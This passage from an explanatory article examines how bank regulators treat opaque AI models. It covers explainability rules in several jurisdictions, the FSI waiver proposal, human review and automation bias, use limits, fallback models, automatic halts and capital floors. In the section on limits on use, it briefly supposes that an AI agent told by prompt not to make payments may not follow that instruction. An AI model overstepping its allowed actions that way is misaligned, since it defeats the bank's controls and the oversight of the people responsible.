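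| Canada | Doubtful. The 2023 draft rules expect validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model |
| Singapore | No general ban, but customers should be able to question and appeal against decisions made with AI |
| European Union | It depends on the use, with tighter rules for decisions about individuals and for capital models |
| United Arab Emirates | No, if the model comes from a third party |

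The Prudential Regulation Authority set out the UK rules in SS1/23, a statement published in May 2023. It defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and expects banks to tell users about a model's merits and limitations. One of the statement's five principles covers measures such as restricting a model's use when it performs poorly, so UK banks' procedures already provide for compensating controls.

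Canada's guideline, E-23, could prove stricter. In the draft, Canada's supervisor expected explanations of how a model reached an outcome. Read literally, that would exclude most neural networks, but the guideline's "relevant stakeholders" may need only a general account. The supervisor issued the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027.

Singapore's principles focus on the customer. A bank could comply by letting refused applicants have a person review the decision, even if nobody could follow the model's calculation. In November 2025, Singapore's supervisor proposed broader guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risk.

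With some exceptions, EU law gives people the right not to face decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Having a person make the final decision may satisfy that rule without making the model any easier to understand. Models that set a bank's capital must meet a different requirement, that their results be "plausible and intuitive". Two Dutch supervisors have noted that AI can produce unintuitive estimates that turn out to be better than a traditional model's. A bank could find such an estimate difficult to use precisely because it reflects a new finding.

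### Risk ratings that penalise opacity

Most of these regimes sort models into risk tiers and require more evidence for higher tiers. Complexity usually raises a model's tier, so they require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

Suppose a bank rates each model from 1 to 3 for impact and from 1 to 3 for complexity, and requires a detailed explanation when the ratings total 5 or more. An additive mortgage model rated 3 for impact and 1 for complexity totals 4, so the bank doesn't require a detailed explanation, even though the model's curves are easy to read. Boosted trees for the same mortgages are rated 3 for both and total 6, so the bank requires one even though the trees are hard to explain.

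The OCC allows banks to rate models by consequences alone, which would put both models in the same tier. This would stop a bank from treating a language model that drafts internal emails as dangerous merely because it is opaque, but the trees would still have to meet the same standard as the additive model.

Opaque models warrant closer checking because a reviewer can miss faults in them that would be visible in a regression. But closer checking can mean more tests, fresher data or tighter limits instead of a fuller explanation.

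### The FSI's proposal for limited waivers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a way to admit some models that fail the standard. For critical decisions, supervisors could require models that are explainable by design, or at least informative explanation methods for black boxes. They recommend using several methods, because one alone may not be informative enough. Developers who prefer a complex model would have to justify it, for example by showing how much it improves on a simpler challenger model under widely varying inputs.

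A supervisor could then waive part of the standard if four conditions held:

- The complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.
- The gap in explainability is limited.
- The risk of the use is acceptable.
- The bank applies sufficient safeguards.

The safeguards include continuous monitoring of the model's outputs and frequent tests, some run by third parties, of whether its results are stable and repeatable. Banks might also need better data governance, human oversight, automatic halts and the ability to stop using the model quickly once a flaw appears.

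The first condition needs a definition. Suppose a bank tests a regression and boosted trees on past borrowers, and each model would have approved 10,000 of them. Both would have approved the same 9,000, of whom 220 defaulted. Of the 1,000 borrowers approved only by the regression, 80 defaulted, compared with 50 of the 1,000 approved only by the trees. The default rates are therefore 3.0% for the regression and 2.7% for the trees. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, so the trees are clearly better on these loans. A supervisor still has to decide whether 30 fewer defaults per 10,000 loans justify a less explainable model.

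As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could let banks use opaque models to calculate regulatory capital only for certain risks and exposures, or could set a stricter floor under the capital figures those models produce. They argue that a total ban would remove banks' incentive to develop models that might measure risk better.

### Human review

Human review is the most common safeguard. The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. Approval suits a few hundred loan decisions a week, but monitoring is the only practical choice for 20,000 summaries a day. Monitoring works only if someone can intervene before harm occurs.

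Reviewers can catch errors visible in a single case, such as the wrong income in a credit memo, but they are unlikely to notice a pattern that shows only across many cases, such as a small effect of applicants' religion on approvals.

People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which is called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it.

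Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

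Showing reviewers how a model works may not help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to absorb.

None of these experiments tested bank staff, who have more time than students in a simulator and are accountable for their decisions. But the results are a reason to measure how well human review works instead of assuming that it does. Few banks yet measure this for generative AI.

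Review can even add errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 lending recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. Reviewers correct half of the wrong ones but also overturn 3% of the 960 right ones. They remove 20 errors and introduce about 29, so 49 decisions are wrong instead of 40. Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × error rate > false override rate × (1 − error rate).

In this example, the reviewers would have to overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations. A bank can estimate both rates by giving reviewers cases to which it already knows the right answer. It should also weigh the errors by their cost, since lending to one future defaulter may cost more than wrongly refusing several good borrowers.

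### Limits on use and fallback models

A limit on use reduces the harm from a failure even if nobody detects it. Suppose a bank lets an opaque model approve up to 5,000 loans of at most $10,000 each. However wrong the model is, the bank can lose at most $50 million of principal, and it can calculate that limit without understanding the model.

The guarantee holds only while people keep to the limit. A bank can enforce some limits in software, such as by giving an agent no access to the payment system. A prompt telling the agent not to make payments is much weaker, because the agent may not follow it. Limits that depend on staff can weaken as people find new uses for a convenient tool. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may document what a system is for, what data it can reach, what it may do and when a person has to step in.

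A loss limit also protects the bank more than its customers. The $50 million cap does not help a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

The April guidance suggests similar limits when a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. Those limits can end when validators finish, but limits on a model nobody can explain may have to stay for as long as the bank uses it.

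A fallback model is a simpler model, or a manual process, that takes over when the main model fails. It lets a bank keep working during an outage, after a vendor withdraws a model, or after someone discovers a serious flaw. It does not detect problems, so somebody has to notice them first.

An additive model trained on the same inputs is an obvious fallback for boosted trees that score loans. But it would also fail if the trees failed because a data feed recorded every missed payment as zero. A language model that summarises 20,000 calls a day is harder to replace, because most banks could not quickly find enough staff to do the work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want banks to be ready to stop using a flawed model rapidly, but cite no tests of how well banks do this. A bank could test this by running its fallback for a day each quarter, with current data and the usual staff.

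### Automatic halts

An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, stops a model when some measurement leaves its normal range. It can catch sudden failures faster than a person can. Suppose a model receives 1,000 applications a day and approves 600 on average. If nothing changes, the daily number of approvals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15.5. A bank that halts the model whenever approvals differ from 600 by more than three standard deviations would halt it by mistake about once every 370 days.

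| Fault | Effect on approvals | How soon the halt works |
|---|---|---|
| A feed records missed payments as zero | Rise to 68% | Almost certainly the same day |
| A vendor's update makes the model slightly lenient | Rise to 61% | About 110 days on average |
| The model approves bad borrowers in place of good ones | None | Never, except by false alarm |

Tightening the threshold would catch the lenient model sooner but cause more false alarms. The bank could also add up small deviations over many days, or monitor other quantities, such as the average debt ratio of approved borrowers. However, monitoring a quantity won't reveal faults that don't affect it.

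The best argument for halts comes from automated trading. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight lost over $460 million and lacked adequate safeguards to limit the damage. A cap on orders could have stopped the software even if no one knew what was wrong with it. The case supports halts for fast, obvious failures, but it offers little guidance on a credit model that goes wrong over several years.

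### Capital output floors

Some banks use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, the total of their loans and other assets after adjusting each for its risk. Their minimum capital is a percentage of this total. An output floor keeps the total from falling too far below the figure under the regulators' standardised approach, which uses set weights. Under the Basel III rules,

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the figure using the bank's models) and (72.5% × the standardised figure).

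If the standardised figure is $100 billion and the bank's models give $55 billion, the floor raises the total to $72.5 billion. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, required capital rises from $4.4 billion to $5.8 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not say how much stricter a floor for opaque models should be. A floor of 85%, for example, would raise required capital to $6.8 billion.

A capital floor limits how far a model can understate risk, whatever the cause. There is good evidence that capital models need such a limit. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that the internal estimates German banks used for regulation systematically underpredicted defaults. The problem was the banks' incentive to report low risk, and an opaque model could make such understatement harder for a supervisor to spot.

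But a floor does not catch errors that leave the result above it. If the right figure is $95 billion and the models give $75 billion, a floor of $72.5 billion has no effect. Nor does a floor improve the bank's lending. If a model confuses safe borrowers with risky ones, the extra capital helps the bank survive the losses but does not correct the model. And if the floor always determines the capital requirement, the bank gains little from a more accurate model, which weakens the incentive the proposal tries to preserve.

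### The case for and against waivers

Supporters of waivers can argue that refusing a better model also causes harm. In the comparison above, insisting on the regression would mean 30 more defaults per 10,000 loans, and creditworthy people would lose loans to others who cannot repay. A strict rule might also encourage banks to produce plausible explanations that are wrong. A waiver at least directs effort towards preventing and limiting damage, as would the systems Hsu argues for, which staff can diagnose and repair.

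Opponents can reply that banks will rarely need a waiver. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report by Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, which notes that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. This supports Rudin's advice to look for an interpretable model first, but it is not a reason to refuse a waiver when that search fails.

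A more serious objection is that several safeguards can miss the same error. The model trained during a pause in loan repayments, for example, gave debt almost no weight. Once the pause ends, each approval still looks reasonable to a reviewer, and the number of approvals may stay normal and so not trigger a halt. A fallback trained on the same data would repeat the mistake. Before the first defaults, only the limits on lending and perhaps the capital floor would protect the bank, because they work even if nobody detects the fault.

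The better performance that justifies the waiver is measured on past data, which may share this flaw. Testing the models on very different inputs, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, could show that predicted risk barely rises with debt, but only if validators think to test for it.

The proposal fits boosted trees better than language models. A bank can measure how much boosted trees improve on a regression and describe the gap in explanation. For a language model that summarises complaint calls, there may be no simpler model good enough for comparison, and the gap in explanation is large. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves suggest that a lack of explainability may restrict language models to low-risk uses.

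Supervisors who grant waivers must also be able to check the conditions and withdraw permission. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that authorities will have to train their staff to understand the evidence banks submit. US agencies do not criticize banks for departing from the guidance, so banks need no waiver from it, and the agencies cannot use one to impose safeguards. The evidence for a waiver applies only to the version of the model that the bank tested. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change when an AI model updates itself, so a supervisor would have to decide when the bank must prove its case again.

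A waiver from model risk rules would also not release a bank from its duties to customers. The OCC's framework leaves banks' underlying legal obligations unchanged, according to Morrison Foerster. A US lender that uses an opaque model must still tell each applicant it refuses the principal reasons for the decision.
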